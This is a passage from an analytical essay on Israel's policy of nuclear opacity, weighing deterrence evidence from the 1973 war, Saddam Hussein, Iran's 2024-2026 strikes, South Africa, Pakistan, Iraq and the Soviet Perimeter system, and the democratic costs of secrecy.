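There is stronger evidence that the arsenal affected Saddam's plans for a larger war. Brands and Palkki (2011) argue in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive reasons. He hoped that once Iraq and Israel could deter each other from nuclear use, he could start a bloody conventional war against Israel. If he needed his own bomb first, he must have thought that Israel's bomb prevented him from fighting that war. He believed this even though Israel had not announced its arsenal, which makes his case the clearest sign that a suspected arsenal can restrain an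 enemy.

The records are probably incomplete, because Saddam told his staff not to write down anything about his secret weapons projects and appointed a committee to erase existing documents. His advisers also avoided telling him bad news, so his recorded conversations may contain more boasting than planning. Iraq has no border with Israel and spent most of the 1980s fighting Iran, so it might never have fought the war Saddam described, whatever weapons Iraq and Israel had.

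### 2023 to 2026: Hamas and Iran

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. It was the deadliest day in Israel's history, and it is hard to see how nuclear weapons could have prevented it. Gaza is a narrow strip next to Israeli towns, where about two million people live. A nuclear explosion there would have killed huge numbers of civilians, spread fallout over Israel and horrified its allies. Hamas therefore had little reason to expect a nuclear response to any raid, however brutal. Earlier that year, Fitzpatrick had asked whether the weapons had much bearing on Israel's troubles with the Palestinians, Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia.

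Iran's attacks are more surprising because Iran is a state with cities, an army and a government to lose. In April 2024 it launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli air strike killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus. It fired about 180 ballistic missiles that October and hundreds more in June 2025, after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its commanders. Iranian officials often talk about Israel's nuclear weapons, so Iran knew about the suspected arsenal when it attacked.

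Iran seems to have judged correctly that Israel would not use nuclear weapons over attacks of this kind. Israel and its partners shot down most of the missiles in 2024, and Israel could strike back effectively with aircraft. The Israeli scholar Or Rabinowitz, quoted by NewsNation, says Israel might consider using a nuclear weapon if it faced an extreme threat, such as an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Missiles with conventional warheads did much less damage than such an attack would, even when they hit apartment buildings in 2025.

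The June 2025 exchange was also a poor test of deterrence because Israel had started that round of fighting, and a government already under heavy air attack may see little benefit in restraint. The same is true of Iran's attacks in 2026, when it was at war with both Israel and the United States. NewsNation's article on the 2025 war cites experts who say ambiguity has strengthened Israel's deterrence against Iran. They could be right about an attack intended to destroy Israel, but Iran's missile strikes give no direct evidence of that.

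In 2026 the fighting also reached the town of Dimona, several kilometres from the nuclear complex. A strike on the town is not a strike on the complex, but an enemy that believed Israel would treat any attack near the complex as a nuclear matter would probably have chosen other targets. The submarine photograph that the army cleared for publication during that war did not persuade Iran to stop fighting either. The National reported that "End the war" was still the first demand of disaffected Republican voters after the American midterm elections that November.

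Nobody outside Iran has a record of its leaders' private discussions in these years comparable to Saddam's tapes, so outsiders can't tell whether Iranian leaders considered a heavier attack and gave it up because of Israel's bomb.

### How often non-nuclear states fight nuclear ones

Non-nuclear states have often fought nuclear-armed ones, so Israel's experience is less unusual than it looks. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) studies conflicts under "nuclear monopoly", where only one side has nuclear weapons. A widely used list of wars from 1945 to 2010 includes 16 between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, and 19 between two non-nuclear states. There were also hundreds of smaller military disputes under nuclear monopoly, and the non-nuclear state frequently started them.

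The figures of 16 and 19 are close even though far fewer pairs of countries have one nuclear member than have none. In 2010, nine nuclear states and about 183 others made roughly 1,600 pairs with one nuclear member and about 16,700 with none, so wars were several times more common per pair under nuclear monopoly. This doesn't mean that nuclear weapons attract attacks. Nuclear states include the United States, Russia and China, which have large armies and interests in many places, while most non-nuclear pairs are countries like Bolivia and Laos that have nothing to fight about. The figures also don't show how many more wars there would have been without the weapons, but they do show that having the bomb does not rule out war with a country that lacks it.

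Avey explains these wars by the attacker's choices. Using a nuclear weapon has drawbacks even against an enemy that can't retaliate with one. It may destroy whatever the war is about, harm friends, bring new countries into the war or encourage others to build bombs. A non-nuclear state can therefore fight as long as it keeps the stakes low enough that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a nuclear strike. In Avey's account, it works out the nuclear state's red lines and gambles that it can stay within them.

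Avey makes the counterintuitive prediction that a non-nuclear state with weak conventional forces has more freedom to fight a nuclear state, because it poses less danger, while one with strong forces has to limit itself carefully. Avey also predicts that in such wars the nuclear state will not face a major danger to its territory, its most important forces or its government's survival, and that the other side's leaders will consider how to avoid a nuclear strike and act accordingly.

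The 1973 war partly fits this. Egypt had strong forces and limited aims, and Sadat tried to make those limits known to Washington and Israel shortly before the war. But Colby and colleagues found that Israel's leaders did not clearly know about them when the war began. The attack looked so dangerous to Dayan that he spoke of the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning Israel itself. An attacker can stay within what it thinks are the other side's red lines and still frighten that side into considering a nuclear explosion, particularly when nobody has said where the lines are.

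### Whether the posture matters more than the bomb

In *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013), the American political scientist Vipin Narang argues that much of the research on nuclear deterrence mistakenly assumes a state can deter armed conflict as soon as it has nuclear weapons, which he calls an "existential bias". Earlier statistical studies recorded only whether each state had the bomb, so they treated Israel in 1970 as equivalent to the United States. Narang compared states by nuclear posture, meaning what weapons a state deploys, how it plans to use them and what it tells others about them.

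*Posturing for Peace?* (Narang 2010) distinguishes three nuclear postures among regional powers. A state with a catalytic posture hopes that the risk of nuclear use will bring a more powerful friend to its aid. A state with an assured retaliation posture protects its weapons so that it can answer a nuclear attack. An asymmetric escalation posture is more aggressive, because the state prepares to use nuclear weapons first, and quickly, if a conventional army invades.

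Narang's statistical results indicate that these postures differ in how well they deter conventional attack, as Shaw notes in a review of Narang's later book, *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*. Asymmetric escalation seems to be the one that works. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of the book, Narang calls this implication "disturbing" because it might encourage states to adopt a posture that makes accidental nuclear use more likely.

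Only a handful of regional powers have had nuclear weapons, so statistics about them depend heavily on a few countries. A state's choice of posture may also reflect how much danger it faces, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Narang's study of Pakistan and India avoids some of these problems by comparing the same two rivals over time. Pakistan changed from a catalytic to an asymmetric escalation posture in 1998 while India kept to assured retaliation, so a change in their behaviour could be due to the new posture. However, both countries also tested nuclear weapons that year and stopped hiding them, so the effect of Pakistan's posture is hard to distinguish from that of its openness.

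If Narang is right, Israel's arsenal is poorly suited to preventing conventional attacks. The alleged blackmail of 1973 would have been a catalytic use of the bomb, and Israel's submarines today fit assured retaliation. Asymmetric escalation would require Israel to convince enemy commanders that it might use a nuclear weapon early against their tanks. Israel keeps its warheads in pieces underground and has published no doctrine for their use, which makes such a threat hard to believe.

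### Maoz and his critics

In *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy*, Maoz (2003) rejects the view, common among Israeli supporters of the nuclear programme, that the policy prevented an all-out Arab attack for more than thirty years. He instead credits Israel's conventional forces and its leaders' greater willingness to use diplomacy after the 1973 war. He also blames the policy for speeding up the region's arms races and proposes that Israel give up its nuclear weapons as part of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

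Egypt fought Israel in 1973 despite believing that Israel had the bomb, then made peace after Israel agreed to return Sinai. Peace removed Egypt's main reason for war, which the arsenal had not done.

Louis René Beres, an American political scientist who supports Israel's nuclear deterrent, debated the proposal with Maoz in Beres and Maoz (2004), in *Correspondence*. According to a similar attack in The Jewish Press (2004), the article ignores the history of Arab calls for Israel's destruction and the failure of Arab states and Iran to keep their legal promises. Iran, for instance, had pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. These are good reasons to doubt that a weapon-free zone would keep Israel safe, but they don't show that the bomb prevented past attacks. Someone could accept Maoz's history and still want Israel to keep the weapons in case its army became weaker or the United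 States less friendly.

Saddam's records are a more serious problem for Maoz's history, and they were not available when he wrote it. Brands and Palkki read them as showing that at least one Arab leader wanted a major war with Israel and saw its nuclear weapons as an obstacle. But Israel's conventional forces were also an obstacle, and Saddam may have overestimated how much an Iraqi bomb would help against them.

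### What a declaration would have changed

Many of these attacks would probably have happened even if Israel had announced its arsenal. Sadat had already told Egyptians that the weapons existed, and Saddam and the Iranian leadership assumed they did. They felt able to attack because they believed Israel would not use nuclear weapons over a war in Sinai or a few dozen conventional missiles, and an announcement would not have changed that belief.

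Openly declared arsenals have also failed to deter opponents. Chinese troops attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, five years after Hiroshima. Avey also cites Vietnam's war with China in 1979 and Serbia's defiance of the United States and its allies in 1999. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, thirty years after Britain's first nuclear test. Opacity can't explain why deterrence failed in these cases.

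The Gulf War allows a closer comparison because Saddam faced Israel, an opaque nuclear state, and the United States, a declared one, at the same time. US Secretary of State James Baker also warned Iraq directly in January 1991. If being explicit about nuclear weapons made a great difference to deterrence, the Iraqi records should show that Baker's warning was decisive, but Palkki did not find this. Saddam also set fire to Kuwait's oil fields despite President Bush's public warning not to.

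A published red line, such as a promise to answer any chemical attack on Israeli cities with nuclear weapons, might have helped more than just announcing that Israel had them. It would have made the threat clearer, but after a small chemical attack that killed nobody, Israel would have had to carry out the threat or lose credibility. And no statement would convince attackers that Israel would use a nuclear weapon in response to a raid from Gaza.

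Opacity makes it harder, but not impossible, to remind an enemy of the weapons during a war. Later in October 1973, Egypt deployed Soviet Scud missiles, which Israel feared might carry nuclear warheads. According to sources that Colby and colleagues consider credible, David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, responded by ordering a missile battery into the open without camouflage. He expected Soviet satellites to photograph it and Soviet analysts to conclude that its missiles could carry nuclear weapons.

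## Undeclared weapons and bluffs in other countries

Israel has the weapons that outsiders suspect it of having, so its history can't show how much of the deterrence comes from the arsenal and how much from the suspicion. Other countries have had one without the other, or both for only part of the time.

| | Outsiders suspected it | Outsiders did not suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Working capability** | South Africa in the 1980s | The Soviet Perimeter system in the 1980s |
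| **Nearly or newly finished** | Pakistan in 1987 | |
| **No capability** | Iraq in the years before 2003 | Most countries |

### South Africa's three phases

South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs and destroyed them before admitting they had existed. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993, confirming suspicions that the Los Angeles Times described as long-held (*S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*). His address, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), dates the decision to build a deterrent to 1974 and explains it by the Soviet threat in southern Africa. Cuban troops began to build up in Angola the following year. Waldo Stumpf of the state Atomic Energy Corporation chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. His account differs slightly, saying that the explosives were officially for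 peaceful uses, such as construction, until about 1977 (Stumpf, 1995).

In April 1978, by Stumpf's account, the head of government approved a strategy with three phases:

1. South Africa would neither acknowledge nor deny a nuclear capability.
2. If an enemy threatened its territory, South Africa would consider telling certain powers, such as the United States, in private.
3. If those powers did not step in to remove the threat, it would consider a public announcement or an underground test.

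The plan had no fourth phase in which South Africa would use a bomb against an enemy. Stumpf says the government ruled that out because it would have brought massive international retaliation, and de Klerk said nobody had ever intended to use the devices. The second phase was therefore aimed at Washington rather than the Cubans. De Klerk said its purpose was to "persuade" the Americans "to intervene", which makes it a clear example of what Narang calls a catalytic posture.

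Such a plan depends on how other governments react. Washington would have had to believe a private claim made during a crisis by a government with an obvious reason to exaggerate, and then protect South Africa instead of punishing it. Akarinohon's *South Africa and weapons of mass destruction*, an online encyclopedia article, describes an even longer chain of reasoning. A test in the Kalahari desert would lead Moscow to threaten Washington with a confrontation unless someone restrained South Africa, and Washington would then press for an end to the war in Angola.

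Pretoria already had some evidence of how the superpowers would behave. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari. A second satellite passed over it a week later, and Moscow informed Washington, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. The Nuclear Museum quotes an American official who said he was "99 percent certain" the site was for a nuclear test. Both superpowers pressed South Africa to stop, and it abandoned the site that August. The United Nations Security Council still imposed an arms embargo in November. The episode showed that a South African bomb would get Washington's attention, but also that Washington might side with Moscow against Pretoria. South Africa's strategy never went beyond its first phase, so it is unknown whether an invasion would have changed American priorities.

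The strategy was partly a bluff for its first year and a half. The device that engineers finished in 1977 contained no enriched uranium, and the next one did not receive any until November 1979. South Africa's silence did not change after that date, so outsiders could not tell from it when the country had become armed. *South Africa comes clean*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that South African spokesmen said only that the country could build nuclear weapons and stayed vague about whether it had. In answer to a parliamentary question, the British prime minister said he had heard about the six devices from de Klerk's statement (UK Parliament's *South Africa*). Prime ministers don't usually reveal intelligence in such answers, but if this one was complete, a well-informed government had suspected the capability without knowing that an arsenal existed.

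There is little sign that suspicion of South Africa's nuclear weapons achieved much. It did not keep Cuban troops out of Angola, where they eventually numbered 50,000. They left under an agreement of December 1988, part of a wider settlement that also made Namibia independent. Nobody invaded South Africa, but the invasion its planners had prepared for may never have been likely.

The phased plan gave South Africa a route from silence to disclosure, and Israel has never published an equivalent. South Africa's plan let the government avoid the consequences of an announcement until a threat was serious enough to justify them. But disclosure would then have come when other governments had the least time to check it. A test would have proved the claim, which is presumably why officials went back to the Kalahari in 1987 to inspect the shafts.

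South Africa disclosed its arsenal to convince people that it no longer had one. It dismantled the bombs in 1990 and 1991 and joined the NPT in July 1991 without mentioning them, since the treaty did not require it to. Some governments then alleged that it was hiding enriched uranium, and President de Klerk complained that the suspicion was harming the country's nuclear exports. He gave inspectors access to the old weapons facilities and their records. They spent 21 months comparing the enrichment plant's operating records with its declared output before accepting, in September 1993, that the declaration was complete.

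### A. Q. Khan's interview

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a large military exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its troops forward. On 28 January 1987, while the armies still faced each other, the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar interviewed Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. Mushahid Hussain, a Pakistani newspaper editor, had arranged the meeting and drove Nayar to Khan's house, where the guards did not ask Nayar's name.

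Nayar describes the conversation in Deccan Herald's *The Father of Pakistan’s Atomic Bomb*, an extract from one of his books. Khan avoided every direct question about a bomb. Nayar then made up a story that the "father of India's bomb" had told him Pakistan had neither the men nor the material to make one. Khan pounded the table and said that Pakistan had one. He then warned that if India drove Pakistan "to the wall", as it had in East Pakistan, "we will use the bomb". India had defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh.

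Khan's outburst had most of the elements of a textbook deterrent threat. He asserted a capability, declared the will to use it and gave a rough red line, a defeat on the scale of 1971. But he was a scientist who had lost his temper, and Nayar could not take notes or use a tape recorder, so he wrote down Khan's words from memory.

The threat also had no visible effect on the crisis. Chari (2013), in *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*, reconstructs how it was reported and received. Nayar offered the story to several newspapers, and the London *Observer* published it on 1 March, one day before India and Pakistan agreed to withdraw their troops from the whole border. An Indian embassy official in Islamabad recalled taking Nayar to see the ambassador, so India probably knew about the threat much sooner. Delhi ignored the warning, and General Krishnaswamy Sundarji of the Indian army thought Pakistan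 was far from having a weapon it could deliver.

Khan later claimed that the conversation helped prevent a war, according to EurAsian Times' *How Pakistani Nuclear Scientist AQ Khan Played A Vital Role In Averting*. But tensions seem to have peaked on 23 January, when the two governments agreed to talk, five days before he met Nayar.

Pakistan may have meant to send a milder message. Nayar believes that Khan had permission to hint at a bomb but not to confirm it. Years later Hussain told Nayar that the interview had been set up to send India a message, and Chari thinks the army, which guarded the nuclear programme closely, probably knew about it. Accounts differ on who approved it. Chari cites an Indian newspaper report that General Aslam Beg planned the meeting, but according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, opinion in Islamabad pointed to Beg's superior, General K. M. Arif.

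If so, the plan failed because Khan said too much. Embarrassed officials had him call the published interview "false and concocted", and Hussain had to resign as editor. A government can use a leak to threaten an enemy without acknowledging anything, but the enemy can easily dismiss it. Indian officials, who already doubted that Pakistan had a bomb, had to decide whether Khan was speaking for the Pakistani state or out of vanity after a journalist provoked him.

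President Zia ul-Haq soon gave a clearer signal. In Time's *Pakistan Knocking at the Nuclear Door*, published in the spring of 1987, he told the magazine to write that "Pakistan can build a bomb", but added that it did not intend to. His statement claimed less than Khan's boast but had more authority because he was head of state. Zia acknowledged that Pakistan could make weapons but still denied that it had made any, so foreign governments had no declared arsenal to punish.

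How close Pakistan was to a bomb in early 1987 remains uncertain. In a 2009 television interview, Khan said he had written to Zia in December 1984 that Pakistan could explode a weapon at a week's notice (Aftergood, 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program*). Khan liked to exaggerate his achievements. But he and Sundarji could both have been right, because a device that explodes at a test site may be too large or fragile for an aircraft to carry.

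### The 1990 crisis

India and Pakistan came close to war again in 1990, this time over Kashmir. By then each had better reason to think that the other could build nuclear weapons, although neither had declared any. Seymour Hersh wrote in *The New Yorker* in 1993 that the crisis had brought them to the edge of nuclear war.

The political scientist Devin Hagerty disagrees. He finds little evidence that either country prepared a nuclear strike, and thinks both avoided war because they knew that fighting could turn nuclear. By contrast, he believes they nearly went to war in the Brasstacks crisis partly because Pakistan's capability was still so new. If he is right, deterrence improved between 1987 and 1990 without any declaration, because growing suspicion had raised p in the earlier formula.

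Hagerty also argues that opacity can make a crisis safer. If Indian generals don't know how many weapons Pakistan has or where it keeps them, they can't count on destroying them all, so Pakistan has less reason to fire first. Hagerty adds that new nuclear states have tended to aim their weapons at cities rather than at the other side's weapons. Such a force is useful even after the enemy has struck, so its owner doesn't have to rush to use it.

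The physicist Steve Fetter gave the strongest reply in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis* (1996). He accepts that India and Pakistan may not have been on the brink of nuclear war but denies that one crisis shows much about the risk. The American space shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before *Challenger* broke apart. Similarly, if each crisis carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, two countries would still get through ten of them safely about 60% of the time. Opponents of the spread of nuclear weapons had argued only that even a small chance of deterrence failing was too high, not that it would usually fail.

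Fetter also thinks uncertainty about an arsenal can make an enemy bolder, because a government may underestimate what the other side has or is willing to do. He points out that American officers' enthusiasm for a preventive war against the Soviet Union declined as they learned more about Soviet forces. A low chance of complete success also does not keep planners from considering a first strike. In 1961 the American military believed that a massive pre-emptive attack should allow the United States to prevail, though it accepted that some Soviet weapons would get through.

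Secrecy can also hide mistakes from the people who might correct them. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 under such secrecy that its troops failed to camouflage the sites properly. Fetter doubts that small, secretive units with little political supervision will keep their weapons safe and well protected. If India and Pakistan kept their weapons in pieces to prevent accidents, the arsenals' survival depended on hiding the pieces from the enemy.

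There are also other possible explanations than Hagerty's for why the 1990 crisis did not lead to war. President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals that May to calm the dispute. Either government might also have decided against another war for ordinary reasons, such as its cost. Without records of their private discussions, nobody can say how much the fear of a nuclear bomb influenced them.

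In *Crisis Intensity and Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*, Krepon and Dowling review five crises between India and Pakistan from 1987 to 2008. The first two took place while both arsenals were undeclared, and neither led to war. In 1999, a year after open tests ended their opacity, the two countries fought the Kargil War when Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. These cases are too few to show that opacity was safer, but they don't support the idea that declared weapons would have deterred better.

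### Iraq's missing weapons

Prewar Iraq comes closest to a test of whether suspicion alone deters. The United States invaded in March 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but it soon became evident that he did not (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*).

Saddam had lost his country over weapons he no longer possessed, and people wondered why he had not done more to prove they were gone. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had wanted Iran to keep believing he might have them. Iraq still regarded Iran as a serious threat after their war in the 1980s. On this view, Saddam was trying to satisfy the United Nations and frighten Iran at the same time.

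There is some evidence that Saddam bluffed. Baliga and Sjöström took the phrase "deterrence by doubt" from a 2006 book by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, which describes how Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons and then "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt. In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake argues that Saddam deliberately obscured the truth throughout the 1990s and until inspectors returned in late 2002. Lake thinks Saddam was addressing several audiences, including Iran and Iraqis who might rebel.

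Another contributor to Duck of Minerva suggests that such a bluff could have been worthwhile for years, while the United States responded with only occasional air strikes, but not once an invasion was coming. A threat that looks useful against one neighbour can therefore be ruinous if a stronger country hears it too.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on Saddam's recorded meetings, finds no new evidence that he bluffed to deter Iran, and offers a simpler explanation for the concealment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations said it would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq disarmed. Saddam ordered his weapons destroyed but tried to hide how large the programmes had been, because he feared that each confession would bring more punishment. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who supervised the weapons work, advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew.

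To hide Iraq's enrichment work, workers at one centrifuge laboratory stripped the building down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also destroyed many of the records that could have shown what had happened to its weapons. A later CIA review concluded that when Iraq eventually tried to prove it had disarmed, it could not do so without those records.

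In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Saddam's officials listed what he might reveal, packed documents from the weapons programmes into boxes and put them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm. A security officer then hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA review called this a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. But the documents contained things the inspectors had not suspected, so Western governments concluded at the time that Iraq was very good at hiding weapons and probably still had some.

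In *Cheater's Dilemma*, which gives this problem its name, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that new revelations made sanctions less likely to end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam's control over his own state made the problem worse. Officials disagreed about what to disclose, and *Sanctions with Inspectors*, summarising her research, reports that some feared even an authorised disclosure would anger him. Outsiders could not tell whether an official was withholding a file out of fear or to hide a secret weapon.

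*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but also blames the United States. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in March 1997 that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". As in 1991, he had no assurance that meeting the obligations would end the sanctions.

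Fear of new punishment explains the Iraqi record better than a bluff against Iran does. It accounts for why Iraq kept admitting whatever the inspectors had already found, and why it suddenly disclosed more after Kamil's defection. The recordings show Saddam and his advisers arguing at length about how to get sanctions lifted, and a deliberate policy of frightening Iran should have come up often in those discussions. Saddam may still have thought that Iranian doubts were a useful side effect.

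The suspicion, whatever its cause, helped bring on the invasion. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, also writing on Duck of Minerva, argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power, which it thought would quickly shift the balance of power. As in Jelnov and colleagues' game, suspicion of a bomb made an attack more attractive. Many governments also suspected Iraq of having chemical weapons, but fear of those did not stop the invasion.

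South Africa escaped the same kind of suspicion because it had kept the production records that inspectors needed, and because it was rewarded for being open. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty. Nobody was trying to overthrow de Klerk, who was negotiating an end to white rule. Iraq had destroyed much of its evidence and had little reason to expect that being more honest would save its government.

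### The Soviet system nobody announced

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all life on the earth's surface if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. Nobody can switch it off. The Soviet leader plans to announce it at a party congress the following Monday, but a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack before then. Dr. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, points out that the machine is useless as a deterrent if nobody knows about it.

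The Soviet Union later built a system that resembled the machine in the film. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, went into service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command failed, officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to retaliate. They would launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Unlike the film's machine, Perimeter left the last decision to people. The public learned of it only in 1993, when the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*.

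Perimeter made Soviet retaliation more likely after an attack on Moscow, but it could not deter an American president who had never heard of it. Suppose he thought that killing the Soviet leaders in the first few minutes would reduce the chance of large-scale retaliation to 30%, while Perimeter actually kept it at 80%. He would have decided whether to attack based on the 30%. The rest of the Soviet arsenal could still deter him because he knew about it, but the extra 50 percentage points would have no effect until after he attacked.

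Perimeter was useful even as a secret, because Soviet leaders knew about it. If radar operators reported incoming missiles, the leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to fire before losing their own weapons and perhaps their lives. Switching on Perimeter made an accidental war less likely, because the leaders could wait to see whether the warning was a false alarm, knowing that retaliation was possible even if they died.

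Moscow's reasons for never announcing Perimeter are less clear. The Soviet military was secretive by habit, and an enemy who knew about the command rockets might have looked for ways to jam or destroy them. But the system's benefit to Soviet leaders did not depend on keeping Washington ignorant of it. They could have disclosed that retaliation would survive their deaths without saying where the bunker was or how the rockets worked.

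## What opacity costs Israel, and the case for disclosure

Secrecy kept Perimeter from deterring anyone, but Israel's silence does little to weaken its deterrence because its enemies already believe it has the bomb. The silence has other drawbacks, some of them for the United States.

### Red lines that allies have to guess too

An enemy can misjudge what would lead Israel to use nuclear weapons. If it overestimates Israel's readiness to use them, it will avoid attacks that Israel would have answered with conventional weapons, which benefits Israel. But if it underestimates that readiness, it may cross a red line by accident, and Israel must then either carry out a nuclear strike it had hoped to avoid or leave the red line unenforced.

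The United States, Israel's main ally, also has to guess when Israel would use nuclear weapons. In 2026 it fought Iran alongside Israel, with American troops stationed across the region. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, told CNN it was risky to fight such a war without knowing Israel's red line for nuclear use. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) carries the interview.

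Some American officials share his concern. Ynetnews' *Democratic congressmen demand Trump break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal* reports that they told the Washington Post anonymously that the administration had discussed what might trigger an Israeli nuclear response and feared that the threshold was lower than Washington had assumed. A passage quoted in Husseini's *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel’s Nuclear Weapons* describes one scenario, in which missiles overwhelm Israel's air defences and kill an unusually large number of civilians. That scenario conflicts with Cohen's view that only a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response, and outsiders have no official document that could show who is right.

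Silence also makes joint planning harder. An opinion article in The Washington Post (2024) describes a war game about a nuclear exchange between Israel and Iran. Afterwards, none of the players felt able to say whether Iran's buried nuclear sites would survive, or whether Washington, Moscow or Beijing would join the war. The article recommends that American and Israeli officials play through such scenarios together.

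Israel could avoid many of these problems by telling Washington its red lines in private. An enemy could still misjudge them, but defenders of opacity think the enemy's doubt helps Israel. In E-International Relations' *Israel’s Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity*, Evron notes that deterrence depends partly on uncertainty and that leaders like to keep their options open. A published red line would also tell attackers how much they could do safely. But Evron calls this only a partial answer. Leaders under great stress tend to fall back on procedures drawn up in advance, he writes, and an open doctrine would let more people examine those procedures before a crisis.

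### Who oversees the bomb

Cohen makes the domestic case against opacity in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010). In his account, Israel struck a "bargain with the bomb" by revealing enough to deter its enemies while admitting so little that its friends could ignore its weapons. He thinks the bargain suited an earlier period but has become incompatible with democracy.

According to Ramberg's review of the book, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, never discusses or reviews the nuclear programme. The prime minister has final responsibility for it and appoints its senior managers. The government does not disclose the chain of command, the doctrine for using the weapons or the safeguards against theft and unauthorised use. Israelis can vote a prime minister out, but they have little information to judge how he or she has managed the arsenal.

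Israeli leaders have settled large questions in this way. In 1976, they disagreed over whether to develop tactical nuclear weapons, and during the dispute Rabin, by then prime minister, dismissed the head of the atomic energy commission, Shalheveth Freier. *Bomb, Opacity, Democracy* (Gerlini, 2011), another review of the book, recounts the episode. Battlefield weapons would have made nuclear use more likely in a conventional war, and the public could have debated whether to develop them without learning any technical secrets.

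Cohen also worries that secrecy leads to bad decisions, because a small group without outside critics is prone to groupthink. He cites the 1973 war and the 2006 Lebanon war as examples of serious Israeli mistakes. Neither was a failure of nuclear policy, so both are only indirect evidence that the nuclear programme is badly run.

Cohen's remedies are milder than his criticism. He wants a law that defines the powers of the atomic energy commission and the prime minister, provides for Knesset supervision and covers safety at the commission's facilities. He would let the censor stop publication only if it was nearly certain to harm the national interest. In The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity*, Cohen said that relaxing the policy was "not a binary change", and he would start by relaxing it for the press while keeping the ban on official acknowledgement. Ramberg notes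 that the proposed law would not require a formal end to opacity. Much of the accountability Cohen wants is therefore possible without an official admission.

Defenders of the policy can answer that secret oversight is enough. Democracies commonly supervise their intelligence services through small committees that meet in private, and Israel could supervise its nuclear weapons the same way. Ramberg accepts that opacity challenges Israel's democratic institutions, but he thinks the authority of an elected prime minister, the limited evidence of harm and the dangers of disclosure justify keeping the policy.

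Secret oversight can catch waste, negligence and disobedience if the overseers are independent and see everything, but voters have to trust that they are and do. A closed committee also can't replace public debate about what the weapons are for. Raz (2016), in *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, separates factual questions about Israel's nuclear programme from normative ones. Israelis could debate whether their country should ever use nuclear weapons first, for example, without anyone confirming that it has them.

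Most Israelis don't seem to want that debate. Cohen himself says the public sees no problem and would rather not think about the subject. This indifference gives the policy some democratic support, but the public's consent can't be well informed when it knows so little about the policy.

### An old reactor

The reactor at Dimona has run for about sixty years. Radiation gradually weakens the metal in a reactor's core, and some parts are very hard to replace. Most countries' reactors are open to international inspectors under the NPT, which Israel has not joined.

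Joining the treaty would not by itself make the reactor safer, because the treaty's inspectors look mainly for material diverted to weapons. The larger problem is that few outsiders can challenge a secretive organisation when it judges its own equipment safe. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian ambassador to the United States, writes in The Cairo Review's *The Worst-Kept Secret* that effective control of a nuclear programme requires a separation of powers between regulators, military commanders and political leaders. Israel could arrange this in secret, but people living near Dimona could not check that it worked.

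Israel has a good reason not to publish a list of the reactor's weak points, since enemies might use it to choose targets. But the risk of attack also makes outside scrutiny more valuable, and the fighting in 2026 reached the town of Dimona. Castro has complained that Washington does not describe its contingency plans for strikes on nuclear facilities. Israel could publish emergency plans and general safety findings without revealing what the reactor produces.

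### The charge of a double standard

Iran has long complained that other governments condemn its nuclear programme while tolerating Israel's. For example, in 2008 the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a 61-page report on avoiding a nuclear arms race in the Middle East, with chapters on Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey but none on Israel. A footnote said the report took no position on whether Israeli nuclear weapons existed, and that for Israel's neighbours the perception mattered more than the reality (Center for Public Integrity, 2014).

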